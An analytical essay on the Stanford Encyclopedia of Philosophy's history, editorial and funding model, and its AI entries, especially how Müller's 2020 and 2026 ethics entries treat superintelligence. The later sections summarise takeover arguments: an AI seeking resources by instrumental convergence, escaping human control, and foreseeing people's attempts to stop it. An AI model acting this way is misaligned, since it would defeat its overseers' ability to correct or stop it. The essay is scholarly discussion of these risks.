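# The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and its coverage of artificial intelligence

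## Founding, editorial rules and funding since 1995

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) is a free online reference work. Invited scholars write its entries, which are long surveys of a topic or a thinker. Other scholars referee the entries, and the authors keep them up to date. The project began in 1995 and had nearly 1,800 entries online by the summer of 2023. Edward Zalta, the founding editor, told Stanford News in 2015 that members of the public are more likely to encounter philosophy through the SEP than through any other academic project, and that lawyers and courts in the United States and Europe regularly cite its entries (*After 20 years, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy thrives on the web*).

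That reach is the main reason to care how the SEP treats artificial intelligence. It is an obvious place for a student or a judge to find out what academic philosophers make of AI. Its coverage includes entries on minds and machines, Vincent Müller's "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics" of April 2020 (rewritten in 2026), and Claus Beisbart's "Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence", which Weinberg (2026), in *Online Philosophy Resources Weekly Update*, listed as new in October 2026. Three terms from the wider debate about AI will recur. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses human intelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable permanent loss. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what humans want or value. How much the SEP covers such ideas, and how soon, depends a good deal on its editorial rules, which are the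 same for AI as for any other subject.

### From a static dictionary to a dynamic reference work

In the mid-1990s, philosophers had no large reference work that was close to current. Macmillan's *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* dated from 1967, and the Routledge encyclopedia did not appear until 1998. Matthew Loy traced the SEP's origins to this three-decade gap in a 2009 case study for Ithaka S+R, a non-profit that studies academic libraries and publishing.

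John Perry, a philosopher who directed Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information, suggested that the centre add a static online dictionary of philosophy to its website. Zalta, a metaphysician at the centre, turned the idea into an encyclopedia whose entries would change as research changed. The SEP's own history dates the start of the project to September 1995, while *A Homepage for Philosophy* (2011), in the magazine *Humanities*, puts Perry's suggestion in 1994. The site went online in 1995 with two entries. One was on Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic. The other was on Turing machines, the abstract computers that Alan Turing used to make the idea of computation precise, and one of the theoretical roots of AI.

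Zalta called the new kind of publication a "dynamic reference work", in which experts keep the refereed entries current and old versions stay in an archive. Allen, Nodelman and Zalta (2002), in *The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, presented it as a way to make information authoritative, comprehensive, up to date and free to read. Journals seldom update articles after publication, and they mostly print what people submit, so nobody is responsible for covering the whole field. Preprint servers have the same limits and no referees. The SEP's editors commission entries to fill gaps, and they referee later updates as well as first versions.

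This plan was hard to administer because every entry in a dynamic reference work has its own deadlines, which recur indefinitely, whereas a journal issue has only one. Colin Allen and Uri Nodelman joined in 1998 and built most of the system that manages these deadlines. They replaced an older file-transfer system with uploading through a web browser, let authors edit their entries remotely, and wrote a program that shows the old and new versions of an entry side by side with the differences highlighted. They also classified every state an entry can be in and every permitted move from one state to another. This allows software to track who owes what to whom and send reminders, so a small staff can run the encyclopedia.

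Zalta was Principal Editor until 2022 and has since been Co-Principal Editor, according to Selling Plato's podcast interview *Dr. Edward Zalta* (2024). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's home page in 2026 lists Nodelman as the other Co-Principal Editor. Allen is an Associate Editor. The project moved from Perry's old centre to Stanford's Department of Philosophy in September 2021. The department also serves as the Advisory Board, which the editors consult when choosing members of the Editorial Board. The Editorial Board is made up of the subject editors, who are each responsible for one area of philosophy. There were about 120 of them in 2011, according to *Humanities*.

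### The path of an entry

When a topic has no entry, a subject editor adds it to the list and proposes an author through a private web page. The principal editor sees the proposal and invites the author. An author who accepts opens an account and chooses a deadline.

The author sends the subject editor an outline before starting a draft. Susanna Siegel, then subject editor for philosophy of mind, said in Quartz's *This free online encyclopedia has achieved what Wikipedia can only dream of* (2015) that there can be a lot of back and forth at this stage. The author then uploads a draft that only the editors can see, and the system alerts the subject editor. The subject editor referees the draft or sends it to outside referees whom a board member has approved. The referees usually ask for changes. Zalta and Nodelman told Quartz that they almost never reject an entry outright, and that when they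 do, the reason is usually bias. Most of the entries Siegel oversaw took at least a few months, and one took years. Authors and subject editors are unpaid.

After an entry is accepted, the staff format and publish it, and software links it to related entries. Four times a year, the system makes a fixed copy of the whole SEP, called the quarterly archive. Scholars should cite that copy rather than the live page, which may change. The archive is also useful for a subject like AI because anyone can compare an entry's current text with its text from a given season.

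The author then has a new deadline to revise the entry within a few years. Significant changes to the content go back to the subject editor as a substantive revision, which carries a new date at the top of the entry. Fixing a typo does not count as a substantive revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *New in this Archive* (2026), the change log for the summer 2026 archive, lists a revision of "Questions" by Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen on 26 May 2026, with changes to the main text and the bibliography. If an author is slow or unwilling, the editors give the entry to someone else. They also split and merge entries. For example, they merged the entry on brains in a vat into a broader one on scepticism.

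### Who may write, and what

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Editorial Information* lists the conditions for authors. An author should have a doctorate in philosophy or "a related discipline" and refereed publications on the entry's topic, but a board member who knows a person's work can vouch for them instead. Someone without an invitation may write to the editors, who will explain the terms for a one-page "pre-proposal". Computer scientists could qualify under "a related discipline", but a writer whose work on AI risk has appeared only in blog posts or company reports normally would not, however influential the work.

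The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content* sets the rules for the text of entries. An entry should survey its topic neutrally and not argue for a view. Authors should avoid the first person, keep references to their own work few, mark controversial claims as controversial and organize the entry around ideas instead of people. They should not advance objections not already in the published literature, though they may neutrally sketch possible ones to illuminate an issue. The most consequential requirement is that the balance of discussion in an entry should match the balance in the literature. If philosophers have published little about some danger from AI, an entry that follows this rule will give it little space, even if its author considers it the most important part of the subject.

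In practice, one author or a small team still has to judge the balance of the literature, and referees check that judgment. The policy reflects this by treating the views in an entry as the author's own, not those of the editors or Stanford. Neutral entries can also make strong claims. Quartz gave the example of Immanuel Kant, whom the SEP called "the central figure in modern philosophy" at a time when Wikipedia called him only "a central figure".

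Entries average 12,000 words, not counting the bibliography, and an advanced undergraduate should be able to read one in an hour or two. Authors should update their entries every four to five years, or sooner if important research appears. (Quartz gave the interval as four years in 2015, while *Humanities* reported reminders after three to five years, with yearly updates for some subjects.) An entry should not get longer with each update, so authors have to make room for new work by compressing older discussions or dropping those that are no longer central. This suits subjects that grow slowly, but in one that grows as fast as AI, adding a topic to the main text means cutting or compressing something else, unless the editors commission a separate entry for it.

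The editor decides which criticisms of an entry are valid, usually after consulting board members in the relevant area. Readers may also send in criticism. If an entry needs revision and its author misses the agreed date, the editors may move it from the active SEP to the archives, where it stays until somebody revises it to meet the criticism.

The SEP's rule on sources probably matters more for AI than for any other topic. Authors must keep the bibliography mainly for refereed publications. A preprint can appear there if it is a version of a paper that a refereed journal has published or accepted. A manuscript that exists only on a preprint site or an author's home page belongs in a separate list at the end, Other Internet Resources, along with useful websites. The entry's author acts as referee for that list, and the subject editors check the choices. AI researchers routinely post results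 as preprints months before a journal or conference accepts them, and some never submit them at all, so much of the current technical literature can only go in this second list. Neither list counts towards the length limit, so an author can add new titles without revising the main text, and an entry written mostly years ago may list a 2026 paper.

### Who pays

Unpaid labour keeps the SEP cheap, but not free. Loy put the budget for 2008–2009 at $214,050, of which $198,000 was pay and benefits for the equivalent of 1.95 full-time staff. For its first two years the project lived on support from Perry's centre. After that came seven grants, which the SEP lists in its own history:

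| Period | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 1998 – Sep 2000 | National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) | $131,400 |
| Oct 2000 – Sep 2003 | National Science Foundation, with NEH support | $528,900 |
| Feb – Aug 2002 | Andrew W. Mellon Foundation | $43,000 |
| Oct 2003 – Sep 2005 | NEH | $300,828 |
| Jan 2005 – Dec 2008 | NEH Challenge Grant | $500,000 |
| Sep 2005 – Aug 2007 | William and Flora Hewlett Foundation | $190,000 |
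| Oct 2005 – Sep 2007 | NEH | $150,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,844,128** |

The Hewlett Foundation's own record, *Stanford University* (2005), lists its grant as $186,886, which barely changes the total. The Challenge Grant went into an endowment, the Mellon money paid for a business plan, and the Hewlett money supported fundraising. That leaves about $1.1 million for building and operating the SEP over nine years.

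In 2002 Helen Agüera, the project's programme officer at the NEH, suggested that the editors plan for the long term. Zalta agreed that it was too risky to write a new proposal every two years and hope the referees liked it. Perry and Zalta had committed themselves to free access, which ruled out subscriptions, the usual solution. The P2P Foundation Wiki's *OER Endowment-Based Funding Model*, citing a 2005 piece by Zalta, adds that subscriptions would lose money because the SEP would then have to pay its volunteers. Librarians were also tired of subscription prices that rose every year. Zalta and a committee of library consortia settled on an endowment instead, to which each library would contribute once.

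The target was $4.125 million, with $3 million to come from libraries (including the NEH's matching $500,000) and $1.125 million from private donors whom Stanford would find. The sum behind it is short. Zalta and Nodelman, writing in 2010 in NISO's *The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Experience*, assumed that the fund would pay out 5% a year:

$4,125,000 × 0.05 = $206,250

The endowment would just have covered the yearly budget of about $200,000. Loy reports an assumed payout of 4.8%, which yields $198,000, or $2,000 less than the budget. Either way, the plan left no room for a bigger staff or a bad year on the markets.

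Libraries generally may not make donations, but they may pay dues to an association, so Indiana University Libraries agreed to host the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy International Association. Indiana University Libraries' *SEPIA* lists one-time dues, which a library can spread over three years. American and Canadian institutions pay $15,750 if the highest philosophy degree they award is a doctorate, $6,300 if it is a master's and $3,150 if it is a bachelor's. Institutions elsewhere pay less, down to $315 in Africa. Members get a banner on the pages their readers see and a copy of the quarterly archives. If the SEP ever closes, Stanford will return their money with any unspent interest and appreciation.

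Some librarians still objected to paying for something that anyone can read for free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Letter to Librarians* addressed this free-rider problem by warning that several big publishers had offered partnerships and that the editors might have to consider one if the plan failed. Loy records a stronger objection, that a library with no subscription to cancel has no way to punish falling quality. Zalta replied that the subject editors, the Advisory Board and Stanford's Dean of Research would maintain the standard. His answer is fair but incomplete, because it leaves quality control to the academics and Stanford and gives the libraries that paid no way to enforce it.

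By the end of 2008 the fund had reached $3.425 million. The financial crisis then hit library budgets, and almost no new members joined. By 2010 the shortfall had grown from $700,000 to $1 million because the endowment had not reached its target on schedule. The editors responded by creating the Friends of the SEP Society, whose individual members pay $5, $10 or $25 a year for well-formatted PDF copies of entries that remain free to read on the web. The society brought in 5–10% of the budget, and Stanford covered the rest of the gap.

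Stanford's share has since become the largest. In 2007–2008 the endowment paid for nearly three-quarters of the budget. By 2015, according to Quartz, Stanford was paying 60%, the library fund about a third and the Friends about 10% (the shares are rounded). If the endowment still yielded about $170,000, and that was a third of the budget, the total would have been around half a million dollars, more than double the 2008–2009 budget. This estimate is rough because it relies on old percentages, but it fits the larger staff Quartz described, of three paid editors and five other Stanford employees who each gave a fifth of their time. In 2022 the O.C. Tanner Company, an employee-recognition business in Utah, made a gift that now has its own fund. The SEP calls the gift generous in its acknowledgements but doesn't state the amount. The home page in 2026 lists that fund, three Stanford offices,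 the library fund, individual donors and the Friends, but no AI company.

The available readership figures for the encyclopedia are old and measure different things. In 2011, *Humanities* reported 600,000 to 700,000 "accesses" a week during the academic year. In 2015, Stanford News reported more than a million "hits" a week, and Quartz reported more than a million page views a month. A hit usually means any request to a server, including one for an image, so page views are a better guide to how much people read.

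The SEP had 1,000 entries in February 2009, 1,478 in July 2015 and nearly 1,800 in the summer of 2023, so growth slowed from about 75 entries a year to about 40. Zalta had told Quartz that the SEP was practically self-sufficient as long as it did not try to grow too much or too fast. Most of the work is now upkeep. Revising some 1,800 entries every four to five years requires 360 to 450 revisions a year, or seven to nine a week. Weinberg listed three revised entries in the update of 19 October 2026, and three new entries and at least nine revised ones in the update of 30 November.

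## AI entries from the early years to 2020

The SEP went online in 1995 with an entry on Turing machines, but it had no entry called "Artificial Intelligence" until 2018. In between, its coverage of AI grew one puzzle at a time. These are the main entries up to 2020, with the date when each first appeared:

| First published | Entry | Author | Central question |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Connectionism | James Garson | Can networks of simple, neuron-like units explain thought? |
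| August 2001 | Computer ethics | Terrell Bynum | What new moral problems do computers raise? |
| April 2003 | The Turing test | Graham Oppy and David Dowe | If a machine can pass for human in conversation, does it think? |
| August 2003 | Logic and artificial intelligence | Richmond Thomason | How can logic capture the reasoning a machine needs? |
| February 2004 | The frame problem | Murray Shanahan | How can a reasoner tell what an action leaves unchanged? |
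| March 2004 | The Chinese room argument | David Cole | Can a program understand anything by manipulating symbols? |
| July 2012 | Computing and moral responsibility | Merel Noorman | Who answers for what computers do? |
| July 2018 | Artificial intelligence | Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu | What is AI, and could it produce a mind? |
| 30 April 2020 | Ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics | Vincent Müller | How should people use AI, and what risks does it carry? |

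The entries from before 2012 are all about minds or logic, except Bynum's entry on computer ethics, which covers computing in general. The entry on the ethics of AI itself was the last to appear in this period.

This order follows the older philosophical debate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artificial Intelligence*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu borrow the phrase "the big three" for the best-known criticisms of AI. John Searle argued in 1980 that a man in a room could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word, and that a computer is in the same position. J.R. Lucas argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a machine with human-level intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human expertise does not consist in manipulating explicit symbols, so programs that only manipulate symbols will never have it. All three arguments are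 about whether machines could think as people do, rather than what such machines might do to people.

### The 2018 entry

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, who build logic-based AI systems, define AI by its goals. They use a grid from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which researchers aim for either human performance or ideal rationality, and for systems that either think or act. They also separate "strong" AI, which seeks machines with all human mental powers, including consciousness, from "weak" AI, which seeks machines that only appear to have them. They discuss at length OSCAR, a program John Pollock designed to implement a philosophical theory of rationality. They also include a section on machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that act ethically, which they call a field "still in its infancy".

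Superintelligence first comes up as a side note to the Chinese room argument. Some thinkers had begun to warn that conscious, malevolent machines might want to kill off humanity. Searle replied in 2014 that his argument already answers this worry, because machines cannot be conscious and so cannot be malevolent or want anything.

In their final section, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu set out an argument that the statistician I.J. Good made in 1965 and the philosopher David Chalmers developed in 2010. It says that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, that this AI will build something more intelligent, and that its successors will eventually build a superintelligence. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu accept that the conclusion follows from the premises but do not judge whether the premises are true. They also object that nobody has explained precisely what it means for one class of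 machine to create a more powerful class. They then turn to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and reject Searle's answer to it, because a machine that chooses its actions without being conscious could still kill people, just as it can win at chess. They are right, since Searle's reply only works against the idea of a malicious machine, which Bostrom's argument does not require.

The SEP's general entry on AI first covered superintelligence eight years after Chalmers's paper and four years after Bostrom's book, in part of a closing section. The SEP had no full section on it until the ethics entry of 2020, about ten years after the paper and almost six after the book.

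### Why it took so long

The ten-year delay for AI risk was shorter than the delay for other AI topics. The Chinese room entry appeared 24 years after Searle's paper, and even the Turing test had no entry until the SEP was almost eight years old. The editors were late with AI in general, so the delay is weak evidence that they thought little of AI risk.

One possible cause is that no editor was responsible for AI. Subject editors propose topics in their own areas, and AI was never an area. The early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) board, from around 2001, had an editor for "Computers and Ethics", Helen Nissenbaum, but none for AI. The *Editorial Board* page had no AI heading in 2011 or 2013, and there was still none soon after Bostrom's book appeared or in spring 2020. The areas closest to AI were philosophy of mind, philosophy of cognitive science, several branches of logic, and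 a small section called Ethics and Information Technology, which Jason Borenstein and Thomas Powers ran throughout the 2010s. Barbara Von Eckardt edited cognitive science from 1997 to 2018 and, according to the SEP's list of past editors, did so alone for almost half that time.

Who holds a seat does seem to matter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Past Contributing Subject Editors*, the staff thank Nissenbaum for commissioning the entries on computer ethics and on computing and moral responsibility, the two earliest ethics entries in the table. But a missing seat cannot be the whole explanation. Chalmers was a subject editor for philosophy of mind before and after he wrote his paper on the singularity, and Colin Allen, the SEP's Associate Editor, had been publishing on artificial moral agents since 2000. The encyclopedia had people who knew the subject, though perhaps nobody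 responsible for finding an author for it. The board still had no AI seat in October 2026, so the SEP published both the 2018 and the 2020 entries without one.

Dependence on volunteers probably explains more. An undated early draft of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, on a server at Bringsjord's university, already has the SEP's layout. It mentions a July 2006 conference as past, and it cites the 1995 and 2002 editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook but not the 2009 one. That suggests a date between 2006 and 2009, roughly a decade before publication. Much of the draft's wording remains in the published entry. Both versions say that the most articulate computers "still can't meaningfully debate a sharp toddler", which nobody would write today. Both also place Lucas's 1964 paper "four decades ago", although by 2018 it was 54 years old. It is unclear why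 the entry stalled. If it had come out in 2007, its authors would have been due to update it soon after Chalmers's paper, and the SEP might have covered the singularity years earlier. Nissenbaum's case is similar on a smaller scale. She left the board in June 2010, and the entry on computing and moral responsibility appeared two years later.

The need for a refereed literature explains some of the delay, but less as time went on. The section on superintelligence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* cites nearly 60 works, about half of them from 2015 or later. The other half was already available by early 2015, including Chalmers's paper, Bostrom's book, a 2012 collection called *Singularity Hypotheses*, and journal articles by Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong. That is enough for a short entry, or at least for a section in a longer one.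 The SEP also didn't apply its sourcing rule very strictly, since the main bibliography of 2020 includes an essay from the magazine *Aeon* and a technical report from Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

Müller gave his own reason in 2020, writing that the ethics of AI was a very young field with "few well-established issues and no authoritative overviews", so he could not simply report what the community had achieved and had to "propose an ordering where little order exists". This is a fair explanation of why an entry on AI ethics as a whole was hard to write, especially for an encyclopedia meant for surveys rather than original proposals. It works less well for superintelligence, because Müller himself lists three books, from 2012, 2014 and 2015, that summarise that debate. Delaying an entry until an overview exists is also somewhat circular, since an encyclopedia is supposed to provide overviews.

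My reading of all this would be too neat if it picked a single cause.

Slow drafting by unpaid authors is the explanation for the gaps that best fits the evidence. The lack of an editor responsible for AI made it easier for gaps to last, and the shortage of literature on the subject mattered mainly before 2014.

### From draft to publication

Müller, then at Eindhoven and Leeds, wrote the ethics entry unusually openly. He put later drafts on the web, advertised them on Twitter, emailed every cited author he could find, and presented the drafts in Reykjavik, Leeds, Bucharest and Eindhoven. Nine people sent detailed written comments, including Powers, one of the two subject editors for the area. Allen and Stuart Russell also commented. This went well beyond the SEP's ordinary refereeing, which makes sense because Müller had to organize a field that had no agreed structure.

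Müller (2019), a draft of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, is dated 3 October 2019 and labelled version 0.96, "near-final draft, reviewed". He expected publication that year, but it took another 210 days. The final draft, Müller (2020), *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, is dated 31 March 2020 and runs to 12,000 words without references, the SEP's average. By then he had cut material on state surveillance and moved or dropped a long passage on predictive policing. The entry went online on 30 April, in an encyclopedia of nearly 1,600 entries, according to the University of Leeds' *Dr Vincent Müller publishes Stanford Encyclopedia Article on Ethics of AI*.

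In the last month before publication, the entry's structure and wording changed as well as its formatting. In both drafts, the singularity had its own main section because Müller thought it concerned both the use of AI and the ethics of AI systems themselves. In the published entry it is section 2.10, the last of ten "main debates", after privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction, employment, autonomy, machine ethics and artificial moral agents. Some claims also became more cautious. In March, Müller called the data that companies hold on people "a scandal"; in April it was "arguably a scandal". The published text marks citations of web-only material, such as a 2018 preprint on malicious uses of AI, as Other Internet Resources, while the March draft cites that preprint like any other work.

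### Superintelligence in the 2020 text

Müller starts from the intelligence explosion. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. The "singularity" is the point after which AI systems take over the development of AI and humans can no longer control or easily predict it.

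The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his version on hardware. Computing power had doubled about every two years since 1970, and he predicted a singularity by 2045. Müller adds an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computing power used to train a single AI system doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a 300,000-fold increase. The arithmetic roughly checks out:

log₂(300,000) ≈ 18.2 doublings, and 18.2 × 3.4 ≈ 62 months

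Doubling every two years would have given only about a sixfold increase over those 62 months (Müller gives sevenfold). He thinks people underestimate exponential growth and offers a test. If someone's first step is one metre and each step after that is double the last, 30 steps cover 2³⁰ − 1 metres, or about 1.07 million kilometres, almost three times the distance to the Moon.

None of this shows that more computing power means more intelligence, and Müller calls equating the two obviously weak. Chalmers avoids this problem by stating his version in terms of intelligence. Müller also lists routes to superintelligence that don't depend on faster computers alone, such as emulating a human brain, biological enhancement, and networks or organisations.

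The argument that superintelligence is dangerous also depends on the premise that a superintelligent system need not be benevolent. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have held that more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. Against this, Bostrom and Armstrong defend the orthogonality thesis. Müller presents it as the view that rationality and morality are "entirely independent dimensions". Bostrom's own formulation is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's thesis and still think that a goal such as maximising paperclips is irrational in some richer sense. The argument for risk requires only the weaker claim that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

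If that is right, a superintelligent system might have preferences that conflict with human existence and the power to act on them, or it might end human existence out of indifference. Müller here defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction, though he notes that some authors define it more broadly. He says it hardly matters in this literature whether the catastrophe comes in 30, 300 or 3,000 years. He also mentions the idea that intelligent species tend to invent AI and die of it, which would help explain why astronomers see no sign of life elsewhere.

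The control problem, in the narrow sense, is how humans can stay in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. In a wider sense, it is how to make sure that an AI system turns out to be good by human standards, which Müller says people sometimes call "value alignment". A faster transition to superintelligence would make control harder, and Müller says this has drawn attention to systems that improve themselves. He gives AlphaZero as an example, but it is a poor one because AlphaZero got better at board games by playing against itself and did not redesign itself. His other examples are more relevant. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and the imaginary paperclip maximiser pursues a harmless-sounding goal with terrible results. In both cases, the problem is that nobody foresaw the consequences of the goal. Müller does not discuss alignment further.

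Müller reports a range of criticisms:

- Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity on which any two agents can be ranked, and neither discusses intelligence at length.
- A singularity might be conceptually or practically impossible, or people might prevent it.
- Luciano Floridi and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia think it is a myth that has little to do with actual AI research. Many practitioners assume the same, though Müller suspects that some of them fear bad publicity or overestimate the practical obstacles.
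- Talk of all-knowing beings and of immortality through uploading has religious undertones.
- Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, holds that the real problem is that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

The point about ranking is the most philosophical of these, but it is a weaker objection than it seems. Even without a single scale of intelligence, a system much better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering could be dangerous. Domingos's point is about priorities, and both problems could be real.

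Müller's tone is sceptical. He calls the participants "technophiles", and in his closing section he asks how much of this philosophy is about AI and how much about an imagined technology. Yet he concludes that the risk deserves discussion even if one thinks a singularity is very improbable, partly because of the size of the possible loss and partly because the sceptics may be mistaken. However good their arguments look, neither philosophy nor AI is a secure enough science to rule out a singularity. This modest conclusion leaves open how much effort the risk deserves compared with bias or surveillance. Müller remarks that writers on existential risk seldom draw on the general ethics of risk, where one would look for an answer.

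## AI coverage from 2020 to the end of 2026

For more than three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the SEP's entry on AI ethics was still the spring 2020 text, which never mentions large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The SEP's change log dates Müller's revision to 27 March 2026, five years and almost eleven months after the entry first appeared. The revision was about eleven months late by the upper end of the SEP's four-to-five-year guideline.

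That delay is fairly ordinary for an unpaid author. The five-year revision interval was a bigger problem, because a revision exactly five years after publication would still have come almost two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The SEP's rules ask for an earlier update when important research appears, but the entry did not get one.

The revision of the ethics entry also came out just after the SEP had made its spring 2026 archive. The log for that archive doesn't list the entry, so the spring copy has the 2020 text. Scholars who followed the SEP's advice to cite a fixed copy could not cite a newer version until the summer archive. By then the 2020 text had been in 24 quarterly archives.

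### What Müller changed

Müller thinks that more has probably appeared on the subject since early 2020 than in all the years before, and that mainstream philosophy journals which used to ignore AI now publish papers on it. He also thinks that his 2020 ordering of the field has held up reasonably well, and he kept most of it:

| 2020 | 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Privacy and surveillance | 2.1 Privacy and data protection | Adds the idea that information should only flow in ways that suit its context |
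| 2.2 Manipulation | 2.2 Human autonomy and manipulation | Convincing fakes are now easy to make, where in 2020 they soon would be |
| 2.3 Opacity | 2.3 Opacity and explainability | Adds a possible "deep" opacity that nobody could remove even in principle |
| 2.4 Bias | 2.4 Fairness and bias | Drops the cases of Amazon's hiring software and the COMPAS system for predicting reoffending |
| 2.5 Human-robot interaction | 2.5 Human-robot interaction | Largely the same |
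| 2.6 Employment | 2.9.4 Economics | Becomes part of a broader section |
| 2.7 Autonomous systems | 2.6 Autonomous AI systems | A total ban on autonomous weapons now looks out of reach |
| 2.8 Machine ethics, 2.9 Artificial moral agents | 2.7 Moral status, machine ethics, responsibility | Merges the two, drops Asimov's laws of robotics and adds work on sentience |
| 2.10 Singularity | 2.8 Superintelligence and existential risk | Adds new arguments and drops several old criticisms |
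| No equivalent | 2.9 Society, politics, economics | Adds politics, the environment and the philosophy of technology |
| Policy under each issue | 2.10 AI policy | Gathers policy in one place |

In the 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text, Müller explains the last of these changes by saying that policy debates are now "largely divorced from philosophy" and more political, legal and technical. Many philosophers helped write the statements of AI principles that governments and international bodies issued between about 2015 and 2020. Lawyers and other experts then took over as governments turned to legislation. His policy section covers the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the European Union's AI Act and the summits on AI safety. He has little hope of worldwide regulation because the United States and China care more about competitive advantage. A separate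 policy section should be easier to keep current, since laws change faster than arguments, but someone who only reads about privacy or weapons now learns less about what governments have done.

Müller also now thinks more is at stake, writing that if AI keeps progressing as it was in early 2026, it will change society as fundamentally as the industrial revolution did. The environment, which had one paragraph in 2020, now has its own section with figures for electricity use. He says AI's impact on jobs is now clearly visible, unlike in 2020, though AI still seems to create more jobs than it destroys.

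Müller observes that writing on the ethics of any technology dwells on its problems, which makes AI ethics look negative about AI, and he says he tries to mitigate this. But the SEP asks authors to match the balance of the literature, so if most of the literature is about problems, his correction departs from that balance. The departure is small in practice, because his entry is still mostly about problems.

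### Superintelligence in the 2026 text

The section on superintelligence no longer comes last among the main debates, and its argument now has two explicit steps. The first is that AI will surpass human intelligence and then develop beyond human control. The second is that once this happens, there is a significant probability of massive harm, including human extinction. Müller says that optimists such as Kurzweil and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accept the first step and expect things to go well, while pessimists such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky think the danger follows from it. Amodei fits poorly among the optimists because he also warns publicly about catastrophic risks from AI.

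Small changes of wording reflect how much closer the subject had come. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2020 text, it hardly mattered whether a catastrophe came in 30, 300 or 3,000 years. In the 2026 text, the numbers are 3, 30 and 3,000. Müller's summary of Bostrom also changed from "AI may kill us all" to "AI may well kill us all".

The most important addition is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. A system whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to win at chess would both do better with more resources. A sufficiently capable system would realise this and try to get more resources, even though nobody gave it that goal. The 2020 text included the paperclip example but did not name the general principle behind it. The orthogonality thesis holds only that an intelligent system could have almost any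 goal, while instrumental convergence is meant to explain why so many of those goals would be dangerous.

Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the two ideas don't fit together, because one relies on a notion of intelligence that includes moral thinking and the other on a notion that excludes it. Müller gives this argument only a clause, but it can be expanded. A system that works out for itself that it needs resources, and foresees how people will try to stop it, must be able to reason about almost anything, so it is odd to assume that it never reasons about whether its goal is worth pursuing. If it does, and changes its goal as a result, orthogonality fails. If it can't, it seems less intelligent than the argument for danger requires.

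Leonard Dung's 2024 paper "Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?" defends orthogonality. Müller cites it without giving its argument, but there is an obvious reply to Müller's own argument. A con artist can understand why fraud is wrong and still not care. A superintelligence might likewise understand morality better than any human and have no motive to act on it, in which case a single notion of intelligence is enough for both ideas. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong must be at least somewhat motivated not to do it, which is an old question in moral philosophy. If not, as seems more plausible, Müller and Cannon's objection is much weaker.

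Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne respond to sceptics who dismiss stories of AI destroying humanity as speculative. They argue that anyone who expects humanity to survive is also telling a speculative story, which they call a "survival story". AI may reach a technical ceiling, governments may stop its development, the systems may turn out to have harmless goals, or people may catch and disable those that don't. These are all predictions about an unprecedented technology, so sceptics also need to defend the ones they rely on.

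This is a good point about the burden of proof, but equally speculative stories need not be equally likely. Humanity needs only one survival story to come true. If there are four, and each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

If each has a 90% chance of failure, the overall risk is 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. But the failures are probably not independent. People too rushed to give AI systems good goals may also be too rushed to catch the bad ones, which would make the overall risk higher than 66%.

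Müller then turns to fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a large benefit that is nearly certain. Suppose that one project would definitely save a million lives and another has a one in ten billion chance of saving 10²⁰ future lives. The expected number of lives saved by the second is

10⁻¹⁰ × 10²⁰ = 10¹⁰

This is ten thousand times as many, although the project will almost certainly achieve nothing. Some philosophers accept this result, and others take it as a reason to reject simple expected-value reasoning. Müller says discussions of existential risk are often "wedded" to a version of fanaticism. That is true of some arguments about the far future, but it is a weak objection to people who think the risk is high, because they don't need fanaticism to justify their concern. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds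 It, Everyone Dies*.

In 2020 Müller complained that writers on existential risk ignored the general ethics of risk. His revised entry drops that complaint and partly replaces it with a discussion of fanaticism. He also cut the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity, Domingos's remark about stupid computers, and the idea that AI might explain why astronomers see no alien life. Luciano Floridi and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia consider the singularity a myth. In 2020 Müller wrote that their view raised "the interesting question", but he now describes them as having tried to stop the discussion of the singularity.

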